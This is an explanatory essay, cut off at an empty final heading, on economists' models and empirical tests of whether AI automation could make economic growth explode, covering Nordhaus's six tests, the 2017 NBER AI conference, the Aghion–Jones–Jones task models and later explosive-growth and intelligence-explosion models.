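Gordon's forecast of 1.2% annual growth in output per hour currently looks too low. Growth has averaged 2.2% a year since late 2019, according to Times of Oman's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026). Gordon's figure covers the whole economy, including government, where measured productivity hardly rises, but that explains only part of the gap. The 3.6% in the headline is one quarter's growth at an annual rate. Productivity rose 2.1% over the past year, the same as the average since 1947.

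American productivity growth has recovered from the slump of the 2010s but remains within its older range. Some of the improvement came before firms had generative AI, and some comes from a recent revision to the data. In March 2026 the Bureau of Labor Statistics raised its estimate of the growth rate for this business cycle from 2.0% to 2.2%, largely because people had worked fewer hours than it first thought. Labour's share of output has dropped to 53.0%, the lowest since the series began in 1947. Automation would lower labour's share, but the share has been falling since about 2000.

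Gordon has not conceded, and in a 2022 paper with Hassan Sayed he attributed the pandemic's productivity gains to firms that laid off workers too eagerly and to the shift to working from home. He also has a bet with Brynjolfsson, who wins if business productivity grows by more than 1.8% a year on average from 2020 to 2029. Given productivity growth so far, Gordon can win only if it drops to about 1% a year for the rest of the decade.

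By the end of 2020, Cowen wrote that the great stagnation might be ending, and in April 2025 he called OpenAI's o3 model artificial general intelligence. Yet he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that year that he expected AI to add only about half a percentage point to annual growth, because people and institutions would slow its spread. Thiel told *The New York Times* in 2025 that AI was probably about as important as the internet had been in the late 1990s, and that stagnation was otherwise continuing.

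Summers said in early 2023 that he did not expect a return to secular stagnation, and that November he joined OpenAI's board, where he stayed for two years. His explanation of stagnation depended on firms not finding enough to invest in. *US economy grows at brisk 3.4% pace in third quarter* (Wiseman, 2026) reports that spending on information-processing equipment rose at an annual rate of 37.4% in the third quarter of 2026. The industry that Summers once cited for needing so little capital now uses large amounts of it, and this spending supports demand whether or not the data centres ever pay for themselves.

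## William Nordhaus's tests for an economic singularity

William Nordhaus, a Yale economist who shared the 2018 Nobel prize for his work on climate change, looked for signs that would show whether heavy investment in computers means an economic singularity is approaching or is one more boom. In practice, he defines a singularity as growth of more than 20% a year, which doubles an economy in under four years. He circulated a first version of *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* in September 2015, revised it in January 2017 and published it in the *American Economic Journal: Macroeconomics* in 2021. Each time he concluded that the singularity is not near.

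### Why substitution decides the matter

The cost of a standard computation fell by an average of 53% a year between 1940 and 2014, according to the 2017 draft. Nordhaus argues that this may do little for the wider economy. People love their phones but still need food, and making anything takes labour, energy and materials as well as information. The effect of cheaper information therefore depends on how easily it can replace other goods in what people buy, or other inputs in what firms produce.

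In the first case, consumers replace other goods with information. If the elasticity of substitution between the two is above one, information takes a growing share of spending as it gets cheaper, and the Baumol effect runs in reverse. Overall growth then rises, but never above the growth rate of the fastest sector. If productivity in information rises by 10% a year, total growth tends towards 10%.

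Even that would take a very long time. Nordhaus assumes an elasticity of 1.25 and starts from computers' share of consumer spending in 2000, about 2%. After a decade the share would be 2.6%, close to the actual figure, and consumption would be growing by 1.26% a year instead of 1.20%. He also examined 89 categories of American consumer spending since 1929. On balance, the categories whose prices fell fastest lost a little of their share, which slowed growth by roughly 0.1 percentage points a year.

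Replacement in production can have a much larger effect, because firms can use information capital to make more information capital. Nordhaus writes output as

Y = F(A × K, L)

where K is information capital, A is its productivity and L stands for labour and every other input. If L is constant,

growth of Y = capital share × (growth of A + growth of K)

With an elasticity above one, the capital share rises towards 100% as information capital piles up. Output then becomes almost proportional to A × K, so Y = c × A × K for some constant c. If people save a fraction s of output and wear is small enough to ignore, capital grows at the rate s × Y ÷ K, which equals s × c × A. Write h for the growth rate of A, and

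growth of Y = h + s × c × A

A is growing, so the growth rate never stops rising. If h is 10% and the second term is also 10% today, annual growth is 20% now, 36% after ten years and 77% after twenty. If the elasticity is below one, the capital share falls towards zero instead, and better computers eventually make no difference.

This is explosive growth, but not a singularity in the strict sense, because output stays finite at every date. *A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement* (2020) points out that Nordhaus does not distinguish the two.

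### The simulation, and why wages rise in it

Nordhaus found the result so surprising that he ran a simulation to check it. He held labour constant, let the productivity of capital rise by 10% a year and set the elasticity at 1.25, as he had in the 2015 version. In the 2017 draft, growth passes 200% a year, the top of his chart, after about 70 years, even though the rate of innovation stays constant.

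Nordhaus considers the objection that physical limits would prevent an economic singularity. He replies that the energy needed for a computation has fallen by a factor of about ten trillion since ENIAC, a computer of the 1940s. This reply is good for computing but weaker for food or steel.

Wages in the simulation are growing by 200% a year by year 80, although workers end up with almost none of total income. Wages rise because labour becomes scarcer relative to machines and still adds something machines cannot. According to a formula in Trammell and Korinek, if the workforce is fixed and labour productivity doesn't improve, wages grow at the rate of output growth divided by the elasticity of substitution. With an elasticity of 1.25, if output grows by 20%, workers' wages grow by 16%, so their share of income falls.

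In Hanson's 1998 model, wages eventually fall as fast as computer prices. The two economists differ on whether a machine can fully replace a person. Hanson assumes that it can do the job just as well, so nobody will pay a person more than the machine costs. In the formula above, this is an infinite elasticity, which alone only stops wages from rising. Wages fall in his model because the machines also keep getting cheaper.

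Nordhaus gets a version of Hanson's result when he divides workers into skilled and unskilled. If information capital can perfectly replace unskilled workers but not skilled ones, unskilled wages fall in proportion to the price of capital while skilled wages rise rapidly. He compares unskilled workers to the "lightning calculators" of the 19th century, people who could add several columns of figures at once and earned a premium for it until adding machines arrived.

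### Six tests in the 2017 draft

If the supply-side model describes the economy, several ordinary statistics should already be moving in particular directions. Nordhaus checked six of them for the United States.

| Sign of an approaching singularity | Evidence in the 2017 draft | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Elasticity between capital and labour above one | 1.08 or 0.66, depending on the method | Ambiguous |
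| Accelerating productivity | TFP growth peaked in the 1950s and was 1.0% a year in 2000–14 | Negative |
| Rising capital share of income | Up by 0.47 points a year since 2000 | Positive, but about a century away |
| Accelerating rise in capital relative to output | Down by 0.2% a year in 2000–12 | Negative |
| Rising share of information capital in all capital | From 4.6% in 1960 to 10.1% in 2012, counting information-processing equipment and intellectual property | Positive, but over a century away |
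| Fast productivity growth hidden by bad measurement | No general acceleration in industries outside computing | Negative |

The elasticity matters most and is the hardest to measure, because capital's share of income may rise either when firms can easily replace workers or when technology has come to favour capital. The higher estimate in the table assumes that technology has favoured neither side, and the lower one allows for a steady bias. Earlier research did not settle which estimate was better, since its own estimates ranged from about 0.7 for manufacturing to about 1.25 for the world economy. For information capital alone, the elasticity was above one over the long run, but for computers it was only 0.6 between 2000 and 2015. Nordhaus comments that the data provide weak evidence on this question, if any.

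Nordhaus derives his date of 2100 from capital's share of income. In the simulation, growth passes 20% a year when that share passes 80%. The actual share was around 40% in 2015, and rising at 0.47 points a year it would reach 80% in about 85 years. Nordhaus allows 20 years either way for the choice of period, which looks too narrow, because by his own estimate the share has risen by only about 0.2 points a year since 1990. At that rate it would take around 200 years. He also warns that part of the increase may reflect housing or mismeasurement rather than machines.

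Nordhaus's test of mismeasurement addresses an argument by Hal Varian, Google's chief economist, that statisticians were missing an explosion of productivity in Silicon Valley. Nordhaus replies that businesses bought 77% of information technology in 2002. If statisticians underestimate how good an airline's computers are, the gain will still appear as higher productivity in air travel. He found no such broad improvement. Even in computers and electronics, productivity growth fell from 11.0% a year before 2000 to 4.5% afterwards.

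That leaves what consumers buy, about 2.5% of GDP. Nordhaus supposes that statisticians understate its improvement by 10% a year, and says this would hide 0.025 points of annual productivity growth. But 10% of 2.5% is 0.25 points. This is harder to dismiss than he thought, because it is a quarter of the TFP growth he measured for 2000–14, but it is still far too little to conceal a singularity.

### How much warning the tests would give

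By 2021 Nordhaus called his conclusion "tentative" and presented the tests as an early warning, according to the opening pages reprinted in the blog post *Professor Nordhaus* (2024). His model is simple enough to rerun, which gives an idea of how early the warning would come.

Suppose capital initially earns a third of income, people save a fifth of output, and the capital stock is worth just under three years' output and depreciates by 5% a year. Under Nordhaus's other assumptions, growth passes 5% a year in about year 7, 10% in about year 30 and 20% in about year 50, so anyone watching productivity would have about four decades' notice.

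His method of extrapolation does less well. Extending the first ten years' rise in capital's share in a straight line puts it at 80% in about year 79. The share actually reaches that level in about year 57, and by year 79 the economy is more than doubling every year. A straight-line projection from American data could give too late a date for the same reason.

The long warning also depends on gradual change, because the model assumes a fixed elasticity and machines that improve at a steady pace. Nordhaus himself gives an example of abrupt change. An airline that cuts its cockpit crew from two pilots to one doubles output per pilot, but if it switches to a drone that needs no pilot, the ratio becomes infinite. Data on the move from two pilots to one are little help in predicting when the last pilot will be removed.

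The tests are even less suited to detecting automated research. Nordhaus quotes I. J. Good on machines that design better machines, but his own model contains no research. Its information capital improves by 10% a year regardless of how many machines there are. He mentions growth theories in which output feeds back into invention, but he sets them aside, partly because productivity had not accelerated and partly because he thought they left out diminishing returns to research.

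The United States spends a little over 3% of its output on research. If machines took over every research job, capital's share of income would therefore rise by about three percentage points, roughly what the existing trend adds in seven years. Productivity growth would pick up only after the automation had happened, once firms were using the discoveries. Nordhaus also notes that faster productivity growth can have other causes.

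### Hanson's reading and other replies

Hanson discussed the 2015 version in a blog post, *Failed Singularity Model*. That version had a slightly different set of six tests, including falling capital prices and accelerating wages but not the elasticity or mismeasurement. By Hanson's count, the best estimates for four of the six had the wrong sign. He also said that the best estimates of the elasticity were below one, a firmer statement than Nordhaus made in 2017. He thought the paper set a good standard and asked whether anyone had a simple singularity model that fitted the data better.

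His own model from 1998 fits flat statistics in one respect, though it gets no credit for this. In the model, growth is steady and the division of income is constant until machine workers are cheap enough to be worth building. Trammell and Korinek describe a similar economy, in which firms build robots only once wages have risen above the cost of a robot. They conclude that rapid growth is likely to arrive eventually, even if current statistics show no sign of it. If they are right, the figure to watch is the cost of a machine that can do a person's work compared with that person's wage, which is not among Nordhaus's tests.

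Nordhaus's paper also attracted readers in effective altruism. One contributor to the EA Forum discussion *Are we approaching the singularity?* accepted the slow trends as evidence against an early singularity and thought economic arguments alone would put the chance of one by 2100 below 50%, but still gave it a meaningful probability. Others compared the paper with Roodman's projection from 12,000 years of world output. Nordhaus uses a few decades of data and makes strong assumptions about how production works, while Roodman fits a long trend and assumes much less about its causes. Neither approach is clearly more trustworthy, and a shortage of data weakens both.

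In *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, Davidson (2021) asked on behalf of Open Philanthropy whether world growth could exceed 30% a year by 2100. According to a summary of the paper, he took Nordhaus's evidence mainly as a reason to doubt explosive growth before 2050. That seems about right for trends that change slowly, though it assumes nothing will change them abruptly.

### The indicators in late 2026

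The published paper's numbers were old when it appeared, and they predate generative AI. In its data archive, *Data and Code for* (Nordhaus 2021), the simulation file's name dates it to June 2014, and the file on capital stocks was last modified that month.

Economists still disagree about the elasticity. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) calls it "empirically contested" and suggests that a single figure for the whole economy may not be stable. Estimates from past decades are also based on machines that could not write or reason.

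Growth in American output per hour has recovered from its slump, so productivity looks like weaker evidence against a singularity than it did in 2017. But growth is still within its usual range.

Capital's share has kept rising. Labour now receives 53% of business output, leaving 47% for everything else. At Nordhaus's rate of 0.47 points a year, the share would reach 80% in about 2096, so his date has barely changed with eleven more years of data. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* repeats the caution that much of the measured rise may come from housing and from firms charging higher mark-ups. Housing affects the business figures less, but mark-ups could explain a good deal of the rise.

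The boom in data centre spending should be raising both capital relative to output and the share of information capital. But information-processing equipment made up only 3.7% of private capital in 2012. Even if it had doubled relative to other capital since then, it would still be only about 7%, far below Nordhaus's threshold of 80%.

Cheap chatbots have revived Varian's argument about mismeasurement, since people may get far more value from them than they pay. Nordhaus's reply still holds for the tools that businesses buy. If those tools were causing a hidden growth explosion, output per hour in the industries using them should be growing much faster than in the past, but for business as a whole it is not growing that fast.

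These indicators may not move much in the next few years. In *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, a working paper from the research institute of the AI company Anthropic, Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) trace how AI capabilities might affect output, wages and the labour share up to 2030. In their modest scenario, AI adds less than half a percentage point to GDP growth by that year. Productivity growth has changed by more than that from one decade to the next without AI, so an acceleration that began this gradually would be hard to recognize.

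### Computer scientists' question, economists' method

Nordhaus acknowledges that he took the question from outside economics. He cites Good for the intelligence explosion, and Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil for the projection that computers will match the human brain. He warns economists that the idea will sound like science fiction to them. These writers had a large following in Silicon Valley, but Good worked in Britain and Virginia, Moravec in Pittsburgh, and Kurzweil in Massachusetts for most of his career.

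Nordhaus also took fears about superintelligence seriously, though he didn't include these risks in his equations. In a section of the 2017 draft on competition between superintelligent machines, he calls it "super-naïve" to rely on Isaac Asimov's fictional laws against robots harming people, since a single unethical designer could leave them out. He expected rival powers to copy any breakthrough before long, probably leading to an arms race in which the machines might be among the adversaries.

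Nordhaus uses the methods of economics throughout. His constant-elasticity production function comes from a 1961 paper by Kenneth Arrow and others, his model of saving is the textbook one, and his analysis of spending shares extends work on the Baumol effect that he published in 2008. His data come mostly from government statistical agencies, and he declared no financial conflict. When the growth economists Aghion, Jones and Jones wrote about the subject, they cited Good, Vinge and Kurzweil for the idea of a singularity and Nordhaus for its economics.

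## The 2017 NBER conference on the economics of artificial intelligence

Nordhaus had studied the singularity largely on his own. In September 2017 it came up at a two-day conference in Toronto attended by some of the world's best-known economists. The host was the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), a private network that includes many leading American economists. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb of the University of Toronto organized the conference. They write in their introduction to the conference volume that they wanted 30 economists to set a research agenda on AI for the next 20 years. They asked invitees to imagine what economics might have gained if a similar group had met in 1995 to plan research on the internet.

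Participants in the conference included two winners of the Nobel prize in economics, Joseph Stiglitz and Daniel Kahneman, and three future winners, Paul Milgrom, Joel Mokyr and Philippe Aghion. Most of the sessions listed in NBER's *Economics of Artificial Intelligence* (2017) were about near-term topics such as privacy, trade and market design. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, for example, presented their explanation of weak productivity growth. But Aghion and two co-authors worked out when a growth model produces a singularity, and Stiglitz and Anton Korinek considered machines more intelligent than people. Kahneman, a psychologist, told the audience that the brain is a computer made of meat and that "there is no magic there", so he expected computers eventually to do nearly everything people can do.

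Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb acknowledge that no chapter focuses on superintelligent machines. But an economist modeling a takeoff could now cite leading members of the profession, whereas Hanson had found almost nobody to cite in 1998.

### Sponsors and guests from industry

The conference was funded by NBER's programme on digitization, the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation, the Canadian research institute CIFAR, and the Creative Destruction Lab, a University of Toronto programme that helps start-ups. No large technology company was among the sponsors. Agrawal, one of the organizers, has a financial interest in the industry. His disclosures to NBER, dated March 2026, state that he is the lab's paid director and owns shares in technology companies.

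Technology firms had more influence through the guest speakers. Vinod Khosla, a Silicon Valley venture capitalist, gave a lunchtime talk. The dinner panel consisted of three prominent AI researchers, Geoffrey Hinton, Yann LeCun and Ruslan Salakhutdinov, who held university posts while working for Google, Facebook and Apple respectively.

The firms' economists kept to subjects close to their work. Matt Taddy of Amazon commented on a paper about market design and wrote a chapter explaining machine learning. Hal Varian of Google wrote about competition, and argued that extra data brings diminishing returns because the accuracy of a prediction rises only with the square root of the amount of data. He also denied that data gives big firms a "network effect" that rivals cannot overcome. This conclusion suited Google, which faced antitrust complaints. It has no bearing on whether growth could explode.

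### Zeira's model of automation

The conference's main contribution to the debate about takeoff was *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, by Aghion, Jones and Jones (2017). Benjamin Jones studies innovation at Northwestern, and Charles Jones is the Stanford economist who developed the idea equation. The three economists treat AI as the latest stage of a process of automation that began with the spinning jenny and the steam engine.

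They start from a model that Joseph Zeira published in 1998. Production consists of many tasks. People do a task until someone automates it, and from then on machines do it. Combining the tasks gives the Cobb–Douglas function, except that α now measures the share of tasks that machines do. If technology improves at rate g, output per person grows in the long run at

growth = g ÷ (1 − α)

If technology improves by 1% a year and machines do half the tasks, growth is 2% a year, because people reinvest part of each gain, as in Hanson's model. Growth would be 5% if machines did 80% of the tasks, and 10% if they did 90%.

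Automation has been going on for two centuries, so Zeira's model implies that growth and the capital share should have kept rising. But both were fairly stable in America for most of the 20th century. Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo had suggested that this was because people invent new tasks as fast as machines take over old ones. Aghion and his co-authors offer a different explanation, based on the Baumol effect.

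### How nearly everything can be automated without faster growth

Aghion, Jones and Jones assume that the elasticity of substitution between tasks is below one, so every task is essential. If it is one half, and technology is otherwise constant, their production function becomes

Y = 1 ÷ (m² ÷ K + (1 − m)² ÷ L)

where m is the fraction of tasks that machines do. However many machines there are, output cannot exceed L ÷ (1 − m)². With half the tasks automated, the limit is four times L, and only further automation can raise it.

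Take one unit of labour and suppose that saving keeps the capital stock worth three years' output:

| Tasks automated | Output | Capital's share of income |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3.7 | 8% |
| 90% | 73 | 27% |
| 99% | 6,700 | 33% |
| 99.9% | 667,000 | 33% |

Workers still earn two thirds of all income when machines do 99.9% of the tasks. The work left to people is essential and grows more expensive relative to what machines make, so it keeps its share of spending. The same number of workers is also concentrated in fewer tasks, which lets the output of each of those tasks keep pace with that of the automated ones.

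If machines take over 1% of the remaining tasks every year, output growth in this example settles at 2% a year. Aghion and colleagues simulate such an economy for 500 years and find similarly steady growth, with a capital share that levels off at about a third. Machines could therefore take over almost every task without growth accelerating.

However, the result depends on how fast automation proceeds. If people save 21% of output and capital wears out by 5% a year, automating 3% of the remaining tasks annually would give growth of 6% and a capital share of 52%. If automation exceeded 8% a year, labour's share would shrink towards zero and growth would settle at 16%, limited only by how fast people could save and build machines. Restrepo pointed out to Aghion and his co-authors that their result does not hold if automation is very fast. A takeoff would presumably involve automation that fast,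 so two centuries of steady growth offer limited reassurance.

The result also requires automation to be the only form of technical progress. If the machines also improve, either growth or the capital share tends to rise. Aghion, Jones and Jones can roughly reproduce recent American data by assuming that automation runs for 30 years, stops for 30 and starts again, but they chose that pattern to fit the data.

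Their model also weakens one of Nordhaus's tests, which treats a rising capital share as a sign of an approaching singularity. In the model, the elasticity is below one and no singularity occurs, yet the capital share rises for generations before leveling off.

### Automating research

Aghion and his co-authors then apply the same reasoning to the discovery of ideas. If machines take over some research tasks and automation then stops, discovery speeds up for a while, but the tasks left to people soon hold it back again. If automation continues, its effect resembles that of a growing number of researchers:

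growth of ideas = (growth of researchers + gain from automation) ÷ β

β, the rate at which ideas get harder to find, is about 3 for the American economy. Suppose the number of researchers grows by 1% a year, machines take over 1% of the remaining research tasks each year, and the elasticity is one half. The gain from automation is then 2% a year, and ideas grow by 1% a year, three times as fast as without automation. This is a large change but not an explosion.

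To get an explosion, they need more extreme assumptions. They call it Type I if the growth rate rises without limit but output stays finite at every date. In a Type II explosion, output becomes infinite in finite time, which is an economic singularity in the strict sense. They give four examples:

| What machines do | Further condition | Explosion |
|---|---|---|
| All production | Technology keeps improving at a steady rate | Type I |
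| All research | β is below 1 | Type II |
| Part of production and part of research | Elasticity of one, and enough automation | Type II |
| Improve their own intelligence | Intelligence also speeds up progress in physical tasks without limit | Type II |

When machines do all production, growth accelerates just as it does in Nordhaus's model with an elasticity above one.

When machines do all the research but people still make the goods, whether a singularity is possible depends on β. Jones's estimate of 3 for the whole economy rules one out in this case, whereas his estimate of 0.2 for computer chips would allow one.

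Partial automation can also be enough if the elasticity is exactly one. With r for the fraction of research tasks that machines do and m for the fraction of production tasks, output becomes infinite in finite time if

r ÷ (β × (1 − m)) > 1

If β is one half, automating half the tasks in each gives 2, so output explodes. If β is 3, machines have to do more than three quarters of the tasks in both. So even if ideas become harder to find as fast as Jones estimates, a singularity would be possible with people still doing almost a quarter of all tasks. But this holds only because machines can make up for scarce labour when the elasticity is one. If it is below one, a few tasks that only people can do are enough to prevent the explosion, so the elasticity matters more here than the difficulty of finding ideas.

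The example of a machine that improves its own intelligence comes closest to what Good and Yudkowsky had in mind, and the paper cites both. Aghion and his co-authors show that even infinite intelligence need not make output infinite, because an economy also needs physical work. A superintelligence would have to improve that work too.

### Their objections to a singularity

Aghion, Jones and Jones doubt that these conditions will hold. Machines may never manage every essential task, in which case the tasks left to people would still limit growth. Ideas may also run out too fast. Benjamin Jones had argued in earlier work that researchers need ever longer to master what others already know, and an AI that could absorb far more knowledge might escape that problem. But if good ideas are becoming scarcer, an AI that is better at finding them would not increase the supply.

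Physical laws could hold back growth even after complete automation. Computers have become about 100 billion times faster since the Second World War, while thermodynamics limits how much more efficient a power station can get. If a superintelligence made half of all tasks free, and the workers who had done them moved to the other half, output would rise fourfold, assuming an elasticity of substitution between tasks of one half. It would then stop growing until someone improved the remaining tasks. Aghion and his co-authors see Moore's law as a warning, because computing has improved enormously without speeding up economic growth.

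Their last objection is that AI could slow innovation by speeding up part of it so much that people lose the incentive to do the rest. If machines supply the first step of each invention and people the second, and new products replace old ones almost at once, nobody earns enough from the human step to make it worth doing.

Aghion and colleagues became slightly less certain of their central point after the conference. In a draft dated two days before it began, they wrote that growth "is constrained" by what is essential and hard to improve. By December they had changed this to "may be constrained". They did not estimate how much these weak links limit growth in practice, a question that Jones later took up with Christopher Tonetti.

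### Reviews of the paper

In 2023 The Unjournal, a project that pays experts to evaluate research in public, published two signed reviews of *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*. Philip Trammell, who co-wrote the survey with Korinek, gave the paper 92 out of 100 and called it the best economics paper yet on the subject. The economist Seth Benzell gave it 80.

Trammell thought Aghion and his co-authors had played down their most dramatic result. Their formula implies, though they never say so, that if machines do all production and all research, output becomes infinite in finite time, however quickly ideas get harder to find. They also end their discussion of explosive growth with reasons it might not happen, including bottlenecks. They expect the copying of inventions to discourage innovation, but do not ask whether similar bottlenecks would slow the copying. Trammell suspected that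 they were worried about how other economists would react. He also found a mistake in their proof for partial automation, though none of the errors he found overturned a main conclusion. Aghion and his co-authors have since posted a corrected copy and thanked him.

Benzell's main objection was to the assumption that people always save the same fraction of output. Suppose instead that young workers save half their wages for retirement and the old save nothing. If automation cuts wages from $67 to $50 of every $100 of output, saving falls from $33.50 to $25. The country then builds fewer machines, and later generations may end up poorer despite better technology, an outcome that a model with a fixed saving rate rules out.

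### Francois on who controls the machines

The conference discussant, Patrick Francois of the University of British Columbia, was more willing than Aghion and his co-authors to imagine machines that do everything better than people. He explains in *Comment on "Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth"* (2019) that he found the views of the industry's AI scientists compelling, and he then turns to the political consequences of such machines.

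Francois argues that once machines do all the inventing, a society can share out their profits without reducing growth, because it no longer needs to reward human inventors. But the first countries to reach that point may be bad at sharing, since they will have got there by protecting property and keeping taxes low. Owners who refused to share could hold on to power for a long time, as the Soviet elite did even without intelligent machines.

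He also expects people to have plenty of political work. In 2035, citizens might tell the machines to maximize human welfare, but by 2050 they might care just as much about other mammals. Someone would have to find out what the machines were doing, explain it to voters and change the machines' goals. Francois assumes, however, that people will have found a way to stop machines that pursue harmful goals, so he leaves out the danger that most worried Yudkowsky.

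### Stiglitz and Korinek, Sachs, Furman and Cowen

Korinek and Stiglitz studied who would gain from machines that replace workers. In principle the winners could compensate the losers and still be better off, but redistribution is costly and people can't insure themselves against a new technology. If machine workers multiply while land stays scarce, rents rise and real wages fall. A government could tax land to compensate workers without reducing the amount of land. If it could not redistribute directly, it could shorten patents so that competition lowered prices sooner, though this would somewhat reduce innovation.

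They ended by discussing superhuman machines, which they expected to widen inequality further. They considered whether people might merge with machines, and whether the bare subsistence Malthus described might return. They took their forecasts of when such machines might arrive from Kurzweil and from a survey of AI experts that Bostrom reported. They mentioned the risk that AI might wipe out humanity only in a footnote, and otherwise assumed that society would survive.

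Jeffrey Sachs of Columbia rejected the idea that capital's share of income is naturally stable. He argued that automation first moved income away from low-skilled workers, and that AI will probably move it from medium- and high-skilled workers to business owners. In an earlier paper by Sachs, Benzell and others, a fall in young people's saving leaves future generations worse off.

Jason Furman, who had been President Obama's chief economist, was calmer. He is not on the conference programme but contributed a chapter to the volume, in which he argued that "we need more artificial intelligence", because AI had so far had little effect on the economy or employment. He worried about inequality and people dropping out of work, and doubted that a universal basic income was the right answer to either.

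Tyler Cowen was the discussant for Korinek and Stiglitz's paper. Cowen (2017) wrote on his blog that "many luminaries were present", and a commenter mocked those luminaries as boosters with no practical knowledge of AI. In his chapter, Cowen argued that economists were neglecting cheaper goods, poor countries and politics. A worker whose pay falls by 10% while prices fall by 20% can buy 12.5% more than before. But poor countries may lose out if robots remove the reason to move factories there for cheap labour.

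### The later meetings on transformative AI

NBER held the conference again in Toronto in 2018, with support from Sloan, CIFAR and the Creative Destruction Lab. A separate meeting at Stanford in September 2025 covered "transformative" AI, meaning systems able to match or surpass people at nearly all mental work. NBER (2025) lists its supporters as Sloan and Microsoft, a major investor in OpenAI.

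Agrawal organized the later conference with Korinek and Brynjolfsson. In 2017 the participants had been free to speculate about transformative AI or ignore it. This time, the organizers write in *Introduction for "The Economics of Transformative AI"*, they told participants to "suspend disbelief" and assume it existed. They described it as a "country of geniuses in a data center", a phrase from Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. In NBER's *The Economics of Transformative AI*, Korinek cited Amodei's expectation of such AI by 2027, along with forecasts by Hinton and by OpenAI's Sam Altman, but acknowledged that the timing was very uncertain.

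The economists had reservations about the industry's hopes. Benjamin Jones argued that experiments, regulators and slow adoption would limit progress even if intelligence were unlimited. He also argued that AI able to do many research tasks would help more than AI brilliant at a few. Susan Athey and Fiona Scott Morton found that workers in countries that import AI could lose their jobs and pay high prices to a few dominant suppliers.

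Restrepo identified the limit on automation's speed in 2017 and later modelled an economy in which machines can do all the essential work. In his model, wages move towards the cost of the computing power needed to replace a person, and labour's share of income approaches zero. Hanson had reached much the same conclusion about wages in 1998.

The largest change was greater attention to catastrophe. Charles Jones presented a paper on how much to spend on reducing the risk that AI will destroy humanity, and *A Research Agenda for the Economics of Transformative AI* (Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal 2025) listed safety risks among nine "Grand Challenges" for economists.

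## Models in which automated research makes growth explode

In 2017, Aghion, Jones and Jones worked out the conditions under which growth explodes in a model, and they doubted that those conditions would hold. Between 2020 and 2023, five other researchers took the possibility more seriously. Four of them worked for a philanthropic funder or for institutes it supported.

### The revival of 2020 to 2023

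The fifth was Korinek, an economics professor at the University of Virginia. He wrote the first version of his survey in 2020 with Trammell, then at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, partly for technical readers outside economics. In the latest version, Trammell and Korinek distinguish between using AI to automate production and using it to automate research. Automating production speeds up growth dramatically, and if the machines that build machines also keep improving, their number might double in the first year and triple in the second. Automating only research has a less certain effect on growth, because research may have limits that more researchers cannot remove.

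Davidson, an analyst at Open Philanthropy, tentatively concluded in his 2021 report that if AI became capable enough, growth had a 30% chance of passing 30% a year this century. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, kept his threshold but measured growth against the highest output of any earlier year, so a rebound from a disaster would not count. Both worked at Epoch AI, an institute that studies trends in AI, and Besiroglu also had a post at MIT. Open Philanthropy supported their paper. In 2025 Erdil and Besiroglu helped found Mechanize, a start-up that aims to automate work, so they now have a commercial stake in the subject.

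Their first argument combines Jones's idea equation with machines that can do any job. Output is then A × K^b, where A is technology, K is the stock of machines of all kinds, and b is below one if doubling the machines less than doubles output. Growth explodes if

λ ÷ β + b > 1

where λ measures how strongly discovery responds to research effort and β how quickly ideas get harder to find. Bloom and colleagues' figures for the American economy put λ ÷ β at about 0.32, so any b above 0.68 is enough. If land and other things that nobody can make earn 5% of income, b is 0.95. Ideas could then get harder to find six times as fast as they do now without preventing the explosion.

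The second argument needs no new ideas at all. Suppose it costs c dollars to build an AI system that does one average worker's job. If labour earns 70% of income, growth exceeds 30% a year when c is below

$150,000 × s^(10/7)

where s is the fraction of output that people save. From the price of chips and a guess at the human brain's computing speed, Erdil and Besiroglu put c at about $15,000. A saving rate of 20% is then enough, which is ordinary for a rich country. But the guess about the brain matters a great deal. At $30,000 per worker, people would have to save 32% of output.

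Their third argument was that a burst of automation within a few years could raise output enormously even if growth slowed again afterwards. They weighed nine objections to these arguments and found none decisive. They took the objection about regulation seriously, though they thought regulation would need lasting coordination between countries. They put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at "about even", but warned against confidence in that number because they were applying growth models far outside the conditions in which economists have tested them.

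### The line between fizzling out and exploding

These arguments require machines that can do nearly every job. There is a narrower route, in which AI takes over only the work of improving AI software. In the idea equation, A then stands for the efficiency of AI software, meaning how much research it can do with a given amount of computing power. If AI systems do all the research and C is the computing power they run on, the supply of research labour L is C × A, and the equation becomes

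Ȧ = δ × C^λ × A^(1+λ−β)

Dividing by A gives the percentage growth rate, δ × C^λ × A^(λ−β). So with a fixed number of chips, growth accelerates when λ is larger than β and slows when it is smaller.

When λ is 1, each doubling of efficiency takes 29% less time than the one before if β is 0.5, and 41% more time if β is 1.5.

| Doubling of software efficiency | β = 0.5 | β = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| First | 12 months | 12 months |
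| Second | 8.5 months | 17 months |
| Third | 6 months | 2 years |
| Tenth | 16 days | 23 years |
| First ten together | 3.3 years | 75 years |

With β at 0.5, efficiency reaches infinity after about 3.4 years. With β at 1.5, it keeps improving indefinitely, but more and more slowly, even though machines do all the research. In this model, an intelligence explosion follows only if λ exceeds β. Yudkowsky had made a similar point informally when he asked whether each gain in a machine's intelligence would lead to a larger one. I. J. Good, by contrast, thought an explosion would "unquestionably" follow once machines could design better machines.

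Researchers usually report the ratio λ ÷ β, which has to exceed one for growth to explode. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli 2026) collects published estimates from one study of computer chess (0.83), two of computer vision (1.2 and 1.26) and one of language models (1.89). The margins of error for chess and vision include values above and below one, while the range for language models, 1.07 to 3.21, starts just above one. The ratio therefore looks much higher for software than for the American economy as a whole, where it is about a third, but the evidence does not reliably show that the ratio for software exceeds one.

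The derivation also treats researchers as interchangeable. Tadepalli points out that this implies enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Ord notes that if A measures only efficiency, the model describes an explosion in the amount of AI labour but leaves out any gain in intelligence. He regards the result as something of a lower bound, since AI systems could also work on making themselves more intelligent.

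### A network of research sectors

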